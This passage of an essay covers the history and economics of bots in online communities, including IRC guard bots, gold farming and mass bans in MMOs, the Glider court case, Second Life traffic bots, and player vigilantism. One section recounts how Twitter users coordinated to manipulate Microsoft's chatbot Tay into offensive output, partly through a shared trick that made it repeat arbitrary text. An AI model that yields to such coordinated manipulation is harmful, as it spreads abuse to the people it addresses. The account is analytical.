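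The official guard, X, was also a better target for attackers than a private Eggdrop, because its failure exposed thousands of channels instead of one. On 4 January 2001, attackers used hundreds of computers to flood Undernet's servers with data, concentrating on the central ones and on the machine in Baltimore that ran X, W and Uworld. Within a week the network had shrunk from 44 servers to fewer than 20. X did not return until 3 March. In the meantime, channel operators took turns guarding their channels around the clock.

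### An arms race or a place in society

Leonard's 1996 article in *Wired* described the history of IRC's bots as an endless contest, in which each fix created a new problem that called for another fix. He expected bots to thrive on this contest and predicted that "the future of cyberspace belongs to bots" (quoted in Carlon, 2022, *Bots as more than human?*).

Latzko-Toth draws on Leonard's work and describes many of the same battles, but he focuses more on what the two sides were arguing about. In his account, bots helped to make the social order of IRC, along with users, administrators and the server code. An Eggdrop that handed out operator status enforced a view of who was entitled to the channel, and on EFnet that view contradicted the official one. He cites the researcher Kei Ishii, who argued that running such a bot was a way of expressing an opinion about how the network should manage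 channels. By the same reasoning, Rose's ban also expressed an opinion about how to manage them.

A bot could last when people with different views could accept it for different reasons. Latzko-Toth gives the example of NickServ, a bot that kept a list of EFnet nicknames and warned anyone who used somebody else's, but could not remove them. Supporters thought it protected their names, while opponents could ignore it by setting their software to hide its messages. EFnet still abolished it in 1994.

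When Undernet debated a NickServ of its own in 1993, only 2 of 17 voters opposed it altogether, but the voters were closely divided over whether it should be able to disconnect people. Undernet never built it. For Latzko-Toth, these disputes raise the general question of whether a program may do what people would not accept from a human being. X met less opposition because it did what channel operators already did, and a human committee decided where it could do so.

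Latzko-Toth (2017) has a good name for this process in *The socialization of early Internet bots*. Leonard's version fits the attackers better, since they moved from nicknames to channels and then to whole servers as each defence improved. EFnet and Undernet began with much the same software and faced the same kinds of attack, but EFnet tried to suppress guard bots while Undernet supplied them. An arms race alone does not explain this difference, which came from what each network's administrators thought they owed their users.

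### Do bots fill gaps that the host leaves?

The history of IRC suggests that, in general, users run bots when they need a job done that the host does not do and a bot can do with little effort. If the host starts doing the job, most of those bots should disappear. Mitchell made roughly this argument for X in February 1995, on the condition that the service provided what users wanted.

Channel operators on IRC needed guard bots that could react in a fraction of a second, partly because attackers were using programs too. Ritzman's joke about chatting had a serious point, since each new guard made it harder for anyone else to manage without one. But the original weakness was in the protocol, and IRC operators could also steal a channel by hand.

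Some bots would have existed even if the host had left no gaps for them to fill. HottubSrv welcomed visitors to the channel #hottub and handed out virtual towels, although critics said its real purpose was to keep a small group in control. In spring 1993, Undernet had about two servers for every user, so there was hardly anyone to attack a channel. Its founders still ran bots, because they enjoyed writing them and learned about IRC by doing so.

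People could also guard channels themselves. Latzko-Toth describes human operators working in shifts after X vanished in 2001, whereas the argument would predict a rush to private guard bots. He cites research suggesting that the shared work brought users closer together and strengthened their attachment to their channels. But the work was exhausting, and the operators had to keep it up for only two months.

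The prediction that bots will disappear once the host does their job is the hardest to check, because nobody counted Undernet's private guards before and after X arrived. The best available evidence comes from the bot lenders. As the argument implies, they did well among people whom the official service had refused or kept waiting. But the network had by then offered an official guard for five years, so an official service was not enough to replace private bots if users found it slow or unfair.

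## Bots run for profit in online games and virtual worlds

People usually run bots in MMOs for money, whereas the owner of a guard bot on IRC wanted to keep a channel. A player without the time or patience to earn gold in a game can buy it from a stranger, which is known as real-money trading, or RMT. The sums can be large. In September 2026, a court sentenced a developer who had worked on *Old School RuneScape*, a revival of an older version of the British MMO *RuneScape*. He had stolen players' gold and, according to GamesRadar+'s *Court sentences disgraced Old School RuneScape dev who stole players' gold*, banked more than £364,829 in cash. Although he stole the gold rather than using bots to earn it, it is the same product that bot owners sell.

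### How long an account has to last

A gold farm's main advantage is its hours. Bots in *Aion* could play for 24 hours at a stretch, Kang and colleagues found, while people hardly connected during working hours. A program needs no wages either, so the owner pays mainly for accounts, computers and software. When the host bans an account, the owner buys or makes another. Whether that is worth doing depends on how long each account survives:

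days needed to repay an account = price of the account ÷ (daily income from gold − daily running cost)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an account with a character strong enough to farm costs $12. The bot collects 250,000 gold an hour for 20 hours a day, and a million gold sells for 20 cents, so it brings in $1 a day. Electricity and internet connections cost 20 cents a day, leaving 80 cents. The operator recovers the price of the account after 15 days and makes a profit from then on.

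| Case | Earnings a day after costs | Days to repay the account |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.80 | 15 |
| Account costs $2 | $0.80 | 2.5 |
| Account costs $24 | $0.80 | 30 |
| Price of gold falls by half | $0.30 | 40 |
| A person plays by hand for 8 hours, unpaid | $0.20 | 60 |

If the host bans a random fraction q of the farm's bots each day, an account lasts 1/q days on average. In the first case, the host must ban more than one bot in fifteen each day to make the farm unprofitable. At one in thirty, the average account costs $12 and earns $24, so the owner can treat bans as an ordinary expense.

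Hosts can raise that expense by punishing accounts together. EVE Online's *Monthly Ban Report* (2026), from the space MMO's security team, says that when one account is caught botting, the team bans every account associated with it, including those that weren't botting. Suppose a farm has ten linked bots and the host has a 1 per cent chance of catching each one on a given day. A bot on its own would last 100 days on average. If catching one gets all ten banned, they last about ten and a half days on average, which is too short to repay a $12 account. But the host has to find the links first, and *EVE* bans players only temporarily for a first automation offence, so the owner eventually gets the accounts back.

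### What bots do to other players

Mark Gerhard, then chief executive of *RuneScape*'s maker, Jagex, told players in 2011 that botting "breaks the game". In the speech, which PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day* reports, he blamed bots for both inflation and deflation. This sounds like a contradiction, but bots can cause either. Economists relate money and prices by

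M × V = P × Q

where M is the amount of gold in the game, V is how often each coin changes hands, P is the average price and Q is the quantity of goods that players trade. Bots that kill monsters for coins increase M and push prices up. Bots that dig ore increase Q and push prices down. If bots add 20 per cent to the gold and 50 per cent to the goods, and V stays the same, average prices fall by a fifth. An honest miner then earns less for the same work, while something rare that bots can't gather may still get dearer.

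The evidence that bots lower the prices of goods is stronger than the evidence that they cause inflation. Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (2026) reports that the prices of heavily botted goods rose by 40 to 90 per cent after a wave of bans, which means players had been buying them at 29 to 47 per cent below the later price. The article relies on YouTubers who follow the market, and other changes to the game could account for part of the rise, but prices would be expected to rise when bots leave. The evidence for inflation is mostly the hosts' own statements. Jagex can count the gold it removes, which came to 26.8 trillion coins from *Old School RuneScape* in 2025, but that doesn't show how much the gold had affected prices.

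Crowding is easier to observe. Kang and colleagues describe bots that kill the monsters and harvest the crops and ore before people can reach them. After the 2011 bans, Daniel Clough, who ran *RuneScape*, said in Engadget's *Free for All* (2011) that players could gather materials again with less competition than before. Clough had an interest in presenting the bans as a success. SirPugger, a YouTuber who investigates bot farms, had less reason to flatter Jagex. He visited a former farming spot in 2026 and reported finding no bots there for the first time in 20 years.

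Stolen accounts have two uses in this business. According to EVE Online's security team, intruders typically strip an account of its goods to sell them. An intruder can also use the account to break the rules at the owner's risk. Jagex's *Player Support* (2025) states that the company's most common reason for lifting a ban is evidence that a hijacker committed the offence. Neither source gives the share of thefts that involve bots, and a thief can empty an account by hand.

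Loss of trust is even harder to measure, but a dispute in early 2024 gives some idea of it. The investment firm CVC Capital Partners had just bought Jagex for £900 million. A source close to CVC told the *Financial Times* that bots were "part of the RuneScape ecosystem", and that if a committed player paid for three accounts, two of them bots, "then so be it". PC Gamer's *Old School RuneScape players revolt* describes the response, including a discussion thread with over 1,000 comments. One player had repeatedly reported an obvious bot and then watched it reach the maximum level, which he did not expect to reach himself. Jagex replied that the *Financial Times* article did not reflect its strategy.

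The players' suspicion had some basis, because a host does earn money from bots that pay a subscription. Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012) reports that Jagex gave up $750,000 a month, or $5 per account, when it banned 150,000 paying accounts. But bots can also cost a host subscription income. In its case against Glider, Blizzard argued that the bot's users reached the highest levels in fewer weeks than other players, and so may have paid fewer monthly fees.

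### What buyers and bot users gain

Glider's sellers said that it helped other players as well as disabled ones. Callahan records their evidence that it let people who worked long hours take part, and that it had improved some users' romantic relationships by reducing the time they spent on the game. The court thought this evidence worth hearing at a trial but did not find that it was true. The sales figures are more certain. By September 2008, the company had sold 120,000 licences, at $15 to $25 each, for a program that played the early levels of *World of Warcraft*, so many customers evidently preferred to skip those levels.

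Bots also supply goods. The rise in prices after the 2026 bans is good evidence that players who bought ore to make armour had been getting it cheaply because of bots. Engadget's interviewer asked Clough whether honest players had replaced the bots' bulk supply. He replied that honest ways of making money were coming back, which was good news for sellers but didn't answer the question about buyers.

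Clough conceded that the "grind", the repetitive work in MMOs, may have encouraged botting, but he argued that players who automate it miss the game itself and lose interest. MDY, the company that sold Glider, argued instead that its program advanced people to the more interesting levels, and both could be right about different players.

The argument from tedium works best for someone who runs one bot on their own character. A farm with 500 bots spares only its customers the tedium. It makes more work for people who still gather by hand, because they find less ore and sell it for less. They may be tempted to buy gold too.

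### Mass bans

By October 2011, Jagex's developers were spending days on changes that bot makers countered within hours, according to Engadget's 2012 account. On 25 October, the company released ClusterFlutterer, an update that protected the game's software against "reflection" bots, which read the game's internal data while it ran. In *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All*, Jagex said it aimed to stop 98 per cent of all bots and promised to stop reflection bots "permanently".

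Jagex banned 7.7 million accounts within a week, a record according to Guinness World Records' *Most bots banned in a week*. The press reported that 1.5 million of the bans came on the first day. But Jagex had already claimed over 1.5 million recent bans in an announcement written before that day, so the press may have confused the two counts.

The fall in player activity, which PC Gamer gives as 60 per cent, is more informative than the number of bans. Many banned accounts may have been idle spares, but a drop in activity means that accounts in use stopped playing. Jagex was offering extra rewards that week, which should have attracted players, but the update also caused delays in the game that may have driven some away. Jagex supplied all these figures. A letter from Mark and Eric Snellman, makers of the *RuneScape* bot iBot, offers some support. In the letter, which Jagex published after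 defeating them in court, they wrote that they had not been able to repair their bots since the update. They may have had to write what Jagex wanted, but their statement is consistent with the fall in activity.

Clough said he was "extremely confident" that *RuneScape* would stay free of bots. Yet Jagex estimated that owners created 100,000 to 200,000 new bot accounts a day. At that rate, they could replace the 7.7 million banned accounts in five and a half to eleven weeks. About 90 per cent of the banned accounts were free, so their owners had lost little on each. Bots later became a problem in *Old School RuneScape*, which opened in 2013. Jagex complained in a *DevBlog* of gold-farming accounts that "plague popular training and resource areas".

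Later figures for *Old School RuneScape* show how large the effort has become. The 2025 total includes bans for any offence, and the 2026 total comes from Notebookcheck.

| Period | Accounts banned | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.9 million | about 133,000 |
| Early 2024 | not given | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 4.29 million | at least 82,000 |
| January to early June 2026 | 6.2 million | about 285,000 |

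A rise in bans can mean that Jagex is catching bots faster or that there are more bots to catch. If owners replace every account they lose, the number of bots in the game equals the bans per day multiplied by the average number of days a bot survives. At the 2026 rate of about 41,000 bans a day, the game could have 41,000 bots that last a day each or more than 600,000 that last 15 days. The farms in the example above would just break even if their bots lasted 15 days, and would be ruined if they lasted only one.

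The lifespan of a bot account would therefore be a much better measure of success, but the published totals don't include it. The higher prices and empty farming areas of 2026 suggest that lifespans had shortened. Notebookcheck also reports that some farmers had become inactive and were holding large reserves of accounts to use when enforcement eased.

Large bans have also recurred in *World of Warcraft* since the suspensions of 2015. Dot Esports' *Blizzard hits another 100,000+ World of Warcraft cheaters with ban hammer* reports 136,014 bans and suspensions in a single September, although these covered every kind of cheating.

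### Blizzard against Glider

A host can also sue the people who sell bots. In October 2006, a lawyer for Blizzard visited Michael Donnelly's home and threatened to sue unless his company, MDY, stopped selling Glider and handed over all its profits. MDY went to court first, asking for a ruling that it had done nothing unlawful. The trial court mostly sided with Blizzard, entered a $6.5 million judgment and barred MDY from distributing Glider. In December 2010, the appeals court reversed much of this in the opinion Callahan wrote.

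Blizzard's copyright argument began with the fact that a computer copies a game into memory to run it. Players needed Blizzard's permission to make that copy, and the terms of use forbade bots. Blizzard therefore argued that anyone who played with Glider was copying the game unlawfully and that MDY was helping them.

The court agreed that players held only a licence and did not own their copies. But it distinguished a *condition*, which limits what the licence permits, from a *covenant*, which is a promise the player makes in the contract. The rule against bots was a covenant, so breaking it was a breach of contract. It could infringe copyright only if it also involved something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or altering the work. Glider did not alter or copy the game's software.

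The opinion illustrates this with a licence to make one copy of a book, in which the reader promises not to read the last ten pages. A reader who makes a hundred copies infringes copyright, but one who makes a single copy and reads to the end only breaks that promise. If the court had ruled otherwise, a software company could have turned any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement by forbidding it in the licence.

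MDY lost under a different law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which prohibits selling tools that bypass technology controlling access to a copyrighted work. Warden, Blizzard's scanner, controlled access to the live game, the changing world that a player sees and hears while connected. It did not control access to the game's code, pictures and sounds, because players could open those on their own disks without going through Warden. MDY was liable because it had marketed Glider as a way past Warden, even though Glider's users had infringed no copyright. The court upheld the order against MDY on this ground.

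The court sent a third claim, that MDY had wrongly interfered with Blizzard's contracts, back for trial. It did so partly because Blizzard's terms in 2005 had forbidden "cheats" and "unauthorized third-party software" without clearly including bots.

A bot seller who did not try to evade Warden would have had a good defence against the circumvention claim, but Warden would have caught the seller's customers. The ruling therefore helped Blizzard against any commercial bot that evaded Warden well enough to sell. It helped less against a farm that wrote its own bot and sold only gold, because Blizzard would first have had to find the farm's owner. Nobody has published a count of *World of Warcraft* bots before and after Glider left the market, but the 2015 suspensions show that botting continued.

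MMOHuts' *RuneScape declares new legal victory over botting* reports that the judgment against the Snellmans required the brothers to pay damages, stop writing bots for any Jagex game, and give Jagex their source code and customer details. Jagex could use the code to recognise the bot and the customer details to find the people who used it.

### Changing what a bot can earn

A farm has to deliver its gold to the buyer, so a game's developer can disrupt the business by restricting what players may give one another. *The Weekly Raid*, an undated column on the site MMOs.com, names *Black Desert Online* as the clearest example of such restrictions. These limits also prevent experienced players from giving beginners useful items, such as a sword.

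*RuneScape* provides a rough test of these limits. Jagex had restricted trade there for several years, and when it restored free trade at the start of 2011, it considered more botting inevitable. By October, bots were overrunning its servers. No comparable game kept trade restricted, so we can't tell how much of the increase the change caused, but Jagex had the most data and had expected an increase.

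Other changes to the rules also affect honest players. According to PC Gamer's 2024 article, Jagex could add delays that would make automation hardly worth the trouble, but everyone would have to wait.

Some mobile games and a few MMOs on computers now include automatic play. *The Weekly Raid* calls this "a complete surrender", which is fair if the aim was to have people do the work. Automatic play removes one grievance, because every player can have the same help without breaking a rule. But someone with a hundred accounts can still profit by letting the game farm on all of them, so a host that wants to stop gold selling still needs to limit accounts or trade.

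Hosts have recently put more effort into punishing buyers. This could work because, as the table above shows, halving the price of gold adds more days to the time a bot must survive than doubling the price of its account. Jagex toughened its penalties for buyers in September 2025. *EVE*'s security team removes the value of whatever a player bought, which often leaves the buyer with a negative balance. Neither company has published the street price of its gold before and after these measures, which would be the obvious way to test whether they work.

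A host may also profit from running its own bots, in which case players who want them gone cannot expect much help from the host. *The Weekly Raid* reports that *PUBG Mobile*, a shooting game from the Chinese company Tencent, filled each newcomer's first few matches with weak bots. This shortened the wait for a match and let beginners believe they were naturally good at the game. According to the column, none of the games that did this had admitted it.

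### Traffic bots in *Second Life*

In *Second Life*, a bot could be profitable just by standing on land. Shop and club owners wanted visitors, and land with more "traffic" (minutes of visits a day) ranked higher in search results, so landowners left bots there. One bot that stays all day adds 1,440 minutes, as many as 48 visitors who stay for half an hour each. Accounts were free, and twenty such bots would match 960 visitors.

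Competition for visitors was severe. In *Exploring Second Life*, Varvello, Ferrari and colleagues monitored the virtual world for six days and found that 30 per cent of its regions had no visitors. An empty shop at the bottom of the search results would stay empty, so even an otherwise honest shopkeeper had a reason to fake visitors.

Linden Lab disconnected any avatar that had not moved for 15 minutes, but owners avoided this by having their bots take short walks. The best attempt to count bots from this period is Matteo Varvello and Geoffrey Voelker's *Second Life: a Social Network of Humans and Bots* (2010). They used a bot of their own to record avatars' positions in a popular region called Japan Resort every 90 seconds for ten days in July and August 2008. It recorded 3,291 avatars.

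Varvello and Voelker had no access to conversations, so they worked from distance:

1. They counted two avatars as in contact whenever they were less than five metres apart.
2. For each pair, they calculated the share of each avatar's time online that it had spent near the other. Friends would have high shares, and a bot that strangers walked past would have low ones.
3. When two avatars met, they looked for a chain of strong ties connecting them through other avatars. If they found only weak chains, they classed the meeting as one between a human and a bot.
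4. They suspected an avatar of being a bot if at least 30 per cent of its meetings fell into that class.

This gave an estimate of 4 to 7 per cent, or roughly 130 to 230 of the avatars in the sample. The most conspicuous came near almost 300 other avatars, stayed connected for about 90 per cent of the study, and returned first after the region went down.

Varvello and Voelker didn't know which avatars really were bots, so they tested the method on their own recording bot. It classed about 90 per cent of that bot's meetings correctly. But one bot that wandered about collecting data doesn't represent the others well, and the method could mistake a shy person who knew nobody for a bot. The region was also unusually popular, and the sample covered about 1 per cent of the avatars that logged in to *Second Life* during those days. The estimate includes greeters and other harmless bots, so it doesn't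 show how many bots were used to raise traffic.

Even a small proportion of bots can distort a measure based on time. If 95 people each spend an hour a day in a region and five bots are each there for 90 per cent of the day, the people contribute 95 hours and the bots 108. The bots then produce more than half the traffic, although they are only 5 per cent of the avatars.

Nino reported that, from 20 January 2010, Linden Lab no longer counted accounts towards traffic if their owners had declared them to be bots. This removed the reward for using declared bots to raise traffic, without banning bots that served as greeters or shopkeepers. But the rule relied on owners to declare their bots, and those who wanted the traffic had a reason not to. Varvello and Voelker's data came from before the change, so they can't show whether it worked.

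### Enforcement in 2026

*AION 2*, the successor to the game that Kang and colleagues studied, needed enforcement almost from its commercial launch in October 2026. GamerHeadlines' *AION 2 Account Restrictions For Botting And RMT* (2026) reports that on 10 and 11 October, NCSOFT restricted an undisclosed number of accounts for botting, gold farming and abnormal trading. The company told players that long sessions of repetitive play were not an offence.

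Blizzard had similar trouble with *World of Warcraft: Forever*. GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard warns WoW Forever players* reports that the company was already banning accounts for real-money trading during the test version. By October, Blizzard was warning gold buyers that they could be permanently banned, according to *Engaging in RMT is not worth putting your account at risk* (Williams and Whitelock, 2026). In the main game, casino bots were a regular presence in the larger cities by June.

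*EVE Online*'s security team has published comparable figures over a longer period. Its *Monthly Security Report* (2019) lists 2,822 bans for botting in September 2019, along with 1,706 for real-money trading and 732 for account hacking. Its report for June 2026 mentions 3,165 bans for automation. Both counts depend on how hard the team looked for bots, and the later one includes accounts that belonged to bot owners but weren't botting. Even so, the team was still finding thousands of accounts to ban almost seven years later.

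No large game with a tradable economy is known to have permanently eliminated profit-driven bots. *RuneScape* came closest for a time in late 2011, and parts of *Old School RuneScape* seem to have come close in 2026. In a video transcribed in Wowhead's *Combating Botting and Exploitative Accounts in Season of Discovery Phase 2*, Blizzard's developers told players that no online game would ever be "completely free of bad actors and malicious accounts".

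## How players used, baited and hunted bots

If online games will always have bots, players have to decide how to treat the ones they meet. Some make use of a bot's predictable behaviour. One player told Foner that saying please to Julia brought more pennies, and User M trained Cobot to start the roll calls she enjoyed. Others provoke a bot for fun, to see what they can get it to do. Players may also punish a bot because the host has not, as the hunters on Pt. MOOt tried to do with the Barney Bots.

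Saying please to Julia harmed nobody. Punishing a suspected bot is more serious, because the player takes over a power that normally belongs to the host and may punish a human by mistake.

### The casino bots

By early June 2026, characters with names such as Gäsínö and Câsinö were standing in the capital cities of *World of Warcraft Classic*, which recreates earlier versions of the game. PC Games' *WoW* (2026) reports that there were sometimes dozens of them. They filled the public chat with advertisements and sent players private messages promising thousands of gold. Mein-MMO's *WoW Classic* explains that several players usually staked gold and rolled dice for it, but the organisers kept the stakes and sold the gold for real money.

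Everyone called these characters bots, but PC Games reports that people were operating them. If that is right, human swindlers were behaving like bots, using many near-identical characters to repeat the same offer.

The game doesn't let characters attack members of their own faction, so players used monsters against the casino bots. Warlocks, who are magicians, summoned demons called infernals that hurt everyone nearby. PC Gamer's *WoW Classic players are in an arms race against annoying RMT casinos* describes a slower method. A player travelled to a distant region, caught a curse that releases a monster when it runs out, teleported back to the city and ran at the casino bot. Players could also lure a powerful monster all the way from the forest of Ashenvale.

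Mein-MMO's *In WoW Classic there is a massacre* reports that the casino bots' owners responded in two ways. They used dozens of accounts to report an attacker at the same time, which could trigger a temporary automatic ban. They also bought boosts that raised a character straight to level 58, to make it harder to kill. PC Gamer points out that a boosted character also came with 25 gold, so protection may not have been the only attraction. The boosts made each bot more expensive, but the money went to Blizzard.

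Tom Ellis, a senior producer on the game, then confirmed on X that advertising a casino was against the rules and asked players to keep reporting the characters "or dropping infernals on them". He said his colleagues were looking for ways to remove the accounts much faster, so that the casinos would earn less and their operators "will hopefully piss off". He promised no announcement of victory, since ideally players would not notice when the casinos stopped. On 16 June, GameStar's *WoW wird aktuell von Casino-Bots heimgesucht* (2026) reported that Blizzard was still working on a solution and players were still hunting.

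Ellis was right to focus on how long the accounts lasted, because a dead character in *World of Warcraft* can come back to life. Suppose, with invented figures, that a casino bot needs two days to earn back the price of its boost. If players kill it three times an hour and each death wastes five minutes, it loses a quarter of its working time and needs two days and sixteen hours instead. A ban on the first day would leave its owner with a loss.

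### The New Order in *EVE Online*

Mining in *EVE Online* is slow. A ship's lasers can work for a long time without attention, so a bot may look just like a player who has stepped away from the keyboard. Much of this mining takes place in high-security space, where CONCORD, a computer-controlled police force, destroys ships that attack others illegally.

On 24 June 2012, a player called James 315 announced in *I have taken command of the Halaima ice field* (2012) that he now ruled one of these mining areas. He enforced his rule by "bumping", ramming mining ships to push them out of range of the ice. CONCORD did not respond to bumping. Miners could avoid it by paying him 10 million ISK, the game's currency, for a year's permit and obeying his Code. The Code required them to avoid "even the appearance of botting", stay at their keyboards and answer in chat when he asked them to.

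*Ultima Online* had a similar test, but there a member of staff asked the question, while here it came from another player who was selling permits. James 315's followers, who called themselves the New Order, or CODE, also began destroying ships. They flew cheap destroyers that could kill a miner in seconds, before CONCORD arrived and destroyed the attackers' ships.

A reporter flew with them for Rock Paper Shotgun's *The New Order Of EVE Online* and heard their justification. "High-sec is too safe," said an agent called Root, who compared the miners to someone who leaves *Space Invaders* running and watches Netflix while the score goes up. Loyalanon, who led the group's main corporation, estimated that at least 80 per cent of the kills would not have happened if the pilot had been paying attention, but that figure covers inattentive people as well as bots. In *Introducing the New Order*,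 Kainotomiu Ronuken (2012) wrote that many players would improve if someone held them to a higher standard, and told recruits they could expect to profit from the fees.

The chat test was a poor way to find bots. In *Miner Bumping*, a discussion that CCP Falcon (2012) opened for *EVE*'s host, CCP, a player called Anslo complained that a silent miner might be talking on a voice channel, reading something or flying several ships at once. If 100 of 1,000 miners were bots and a third of the other 900 missed the message, 400 ships would stay silent, and 300 of them would belong to people. The Code avoided this problem by making inattention an offence too. Its term "bot-aspirant" covered people who played like bots, so agents could treat an absent person as a fair target.

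Failing to dodge a bump was no better evidence that a miner was a bot. In *GM Response On Bumping* (2013), one player claimed that a miner could simply move aside, and another replied that the bots were not that sophisticated. But Kimo Khan, a miner who had tried to escape, said his barge was too slow to avoid being hit.

### Enforcement or extortion?

Critics said that the New Order used the fight against bots as a pretext for extorting money. James 315's own account supports much of this charge. At an earlier mining site, he had told miners "giev 1 mil or bump", and doubled the price for anyone who threatened to complain to CCP. At Halaima, after CCP warned him about harassment, he argued that bumping was a business, and cited his earlier profit of more than 100 million ISK as evidence. His Code also forbade miners to complain about him to CCP, and those who did could be charged three times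 as much for a permit.

Extortion is not necessarily against the rules in *EVE*, though. CCP Falcon described bumping as a valid part of the game and told players to complain if it continued despite their efforts to avoid it. Some players thought extortion made bumping more legitimate, because it gave the attacker a reason. The extortion charge matters mainly because it casts doubt on the New Order's claim to be acting against bots.

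The group's rewards also favoured attacks on people. An unattended bot could not buy a permit or lose its temper, and angry reactions were part of the entertainment. Rock Paper Shotgun describes agents scolding pilots whose ships they had just destroyed, pressing them to recite the rules they had broken, and posting the angry replies on the group's website. Permits did not guarantee safety. Javen Kai, whose alliance was at war with the New Order, called its stated ideals "just propaganda".

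*Veekay Tehsu's 13 Theses for The New Order*, written by a former agent of the group, says that colleagues often struck without warning and did the work for the fees or for the pleasure of destroying miners. Agents did not have to report their kills or permit sales. Another player replied that ten bot battleships had been mining around the clock in the Uphene system for weeks, and suggested that the group go there if it really wanted to fight bots. Nobody in the thread verified the claim about Uphene, but the rules of the group's hunting contest also suggest that bots were not the priority. *The Great Crusade* invited players to help save *EVE* from bots and "bot-aspirants", then specified that "Anything with a mining laser qualifies". Killing someone who tried to protect miners also counted.

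CCP allowed the New Order to continue but set limits. In January 2013, a Game Master ruled that repeatedly following and bumping a miner who had tried to move elsewhere could count as harassment. In a statement published by EN24 (2014) in March 2014, CCP promised to punish real-life harassment. CCP also banned many New Order members, allegedly for verbal abuse. Loyalanon complained that CCP was harder on his side than on opponents who threatened his children.

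### Baiting Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and openly presented it as a chatbot, so nobody had to work out that it was a bot. Tay had the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. It learned from its conversations and could joke, play games and comment on pictures.

*Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes how users set out to make Microsoft's chatbot Tay offensive. Within a day they had it praising Hitler, and it also insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer who campaigned against harassment. Some of this required no learning by Tay, because people on the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared a way to make it repeat whatever they wanted. The provocation relied on predictable behaviour, as hostile text aimed at AI agents does now. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours, tried again a week later, and soon had to withdraw it a second time.

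Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Peter Lee, who headed its research division, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". Critics answered that Microsoft should have designed Tay with Twitter's notorious harassment in mind.

To find out how users explained the episode, Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different person, and sorted them by theme. They found two broad reactions:

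- *Tay as a victim.* These users saw the program as naive and blamed people for corrupting it. One remarked that it takes a village to raise a child, but that this village was Twitter.
- *Tay as a threat.* These users saw a technology out of control, and often compared it with the machines in the *Terminator* films.

Neff and Nagy found neither explanation satisfactory. They used the term "symbiotic agency" for how a program's design and its users' actions together produce its behavior. Their best evidence is XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot built on similar technology, which had 20 million registered users in China and no comparable collapse. But China's social networks also differed from Twitter in how public they were, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the users and how much from the platform.

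The study does not give the number of tweets in each group, so we can't tell which view was more common. It covers what people said about Tay both during its first day and afterwards, and many of these people may have had no part in provoking it. The findings are therefore better evidence of how people assigned blame than of why some of them baited the bot.

Being openly a bot did not protect Tay from abuse, but the case doesn't show that openness caused the abuse. Barry had sworn at Julia while he still half believed she was a woman. Tay's users also harmed Quinn, who had to read the insults. People who bait a bot in public may make the bot unpleasant for bystanders.

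### Should players do the host's work?

*World of Warcraft* players had clear reason to act against the casino bots themselves. The bots had been taking players' gold and blocking chat for weeks before Ellis replied. Mein-MMO quotes a Reddit user who enjoyed seeing players do a better job than Blizzard. Killing the bots also gave victims an option besides filing reports.

When a host is slow to act, players can protest instead of attacking suspected bots. In 2020, players dressed as orcs marched through *World of Warcraft Classic* to protest against cheating. Rock Paper Shotgun's *World Of Warcraft Classic just booted over 74,000 bot accounts* mentions the march shortly before reporting the bans, but doesn't show that the march led to them. A protest puts pressure on the company without requiring players to decide which accounts are bots. Being harmed by bots gives players good reason to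 want action but doesn't make them reliable judges of who is a bot, and James 315 had not even claimed that bots had harmed him.

The most obvious danger is misidentifying a target. Yee's players had taken ordinary Chinese speakers for farmers, and suspicion based on origin may be returning, since GRYOnline.pl's *WoW Forever już zaczyna mieć problem z botami* reports that players trace that game's bots to Asia. Defenders of self-help can reply that some targets are recognizable by what they do. A character called Gäsínö that offers a dice game is breaking Blizzard's rule whether or not a person is typing. If someone kills it by mistake, its player loses a few minutes, whereas an *EVE* miner could lose a ship that had taken months to earn. The casino hunters could still hurt bystanders, because an infernal attacks whoever is nearby.

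Self-help can also escalate. The casino owners' mass reports put honest players at risk of a ban. In *EVE*, the New Order had moved on to freighters by April 2014, and EN24's *Jester’s Trek* (2014) described it as an enterprise worth about 100 billion ISK a year, the price of 10,000 permits. Ripard Teg, who wrote the piece, considered fifteen ways to stop the group and rated none better than "low to moderate". He thought the most promising way to save individual miners was to have other ships stand by and repair them, but that this was so dull it might also have the "biggest botting factor". A campaign against bots could therefore have encouraged more of them.

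Escalation can cost the bots' owners money, as the boosts show, and they may give up if the cost rises far enough. But a boosted character was also harder to kill, and the casinos were still there a week after the boosts made the news.

The New Order shows how people can use self-help as a pretext for harassment. Asking whose rule the hunters are enforcing helps distinguish the two. Marcus Carter, in the journal *Game Studies*, distinguishes formal rules, which an authority sets, from informal rules, which a community of players works out together. The casino hunters enforced a formal rule and charged nobody. James 315 wrote his Code himself, joked that he had done so as the miners' proxy, and sold exemptions from its penalties.

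The natural reply to this objection is to set limits, as CCP did, because a host can let players act against bots and still punish those who abuse that permission. But the host must then supervise the hunters, decide when a chase has become harassment and hear complaints from both sides. A host that is too slow to remove bots may also be too slow to restrain the players who hunt them.

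## Is it wrong not to tell people that bots are present?

The players who hunted casino bots could point to what the bots had cost them, in gold and in a chat channel they could hardly use. Other undisclosed bots take nothing. Julia cost Barry only his time, and a bot that a games company puts into a match to lose may leave its opponent happier than before. People object to these bots too, and their objection amounts to an argument with four premises:

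1. People join a community or a match to deal with other people.
2. An unmarked bot leads them to believe that they are doing so.
3. They have not agreed to be misled about this.
4. Misleading people about something that matters to them, without their agreement, wrongs them even if they lose nothing else.

If all four premises are true, whoever runs the bot wrongs the people who meet it. The fourth premise depends on the idea that a person can be wronged without losing anything, which some people will find odd. But if someone reads a neighbour's letters and puts them back, the neighbour has lost nothing and still has a complaint. EFF made much the same argument about Warden.

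### What people come for

The first premise is truer of some places than of others. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. The forum's moderators call it "a decidedly human space" in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). Someone who wants to play a shooting game for twenty minutes may care much less whether the other players are human. One player of *PUBG: Battlegrounds* told researchers, as praise, that a match with bots hardly felt different from playing against people.

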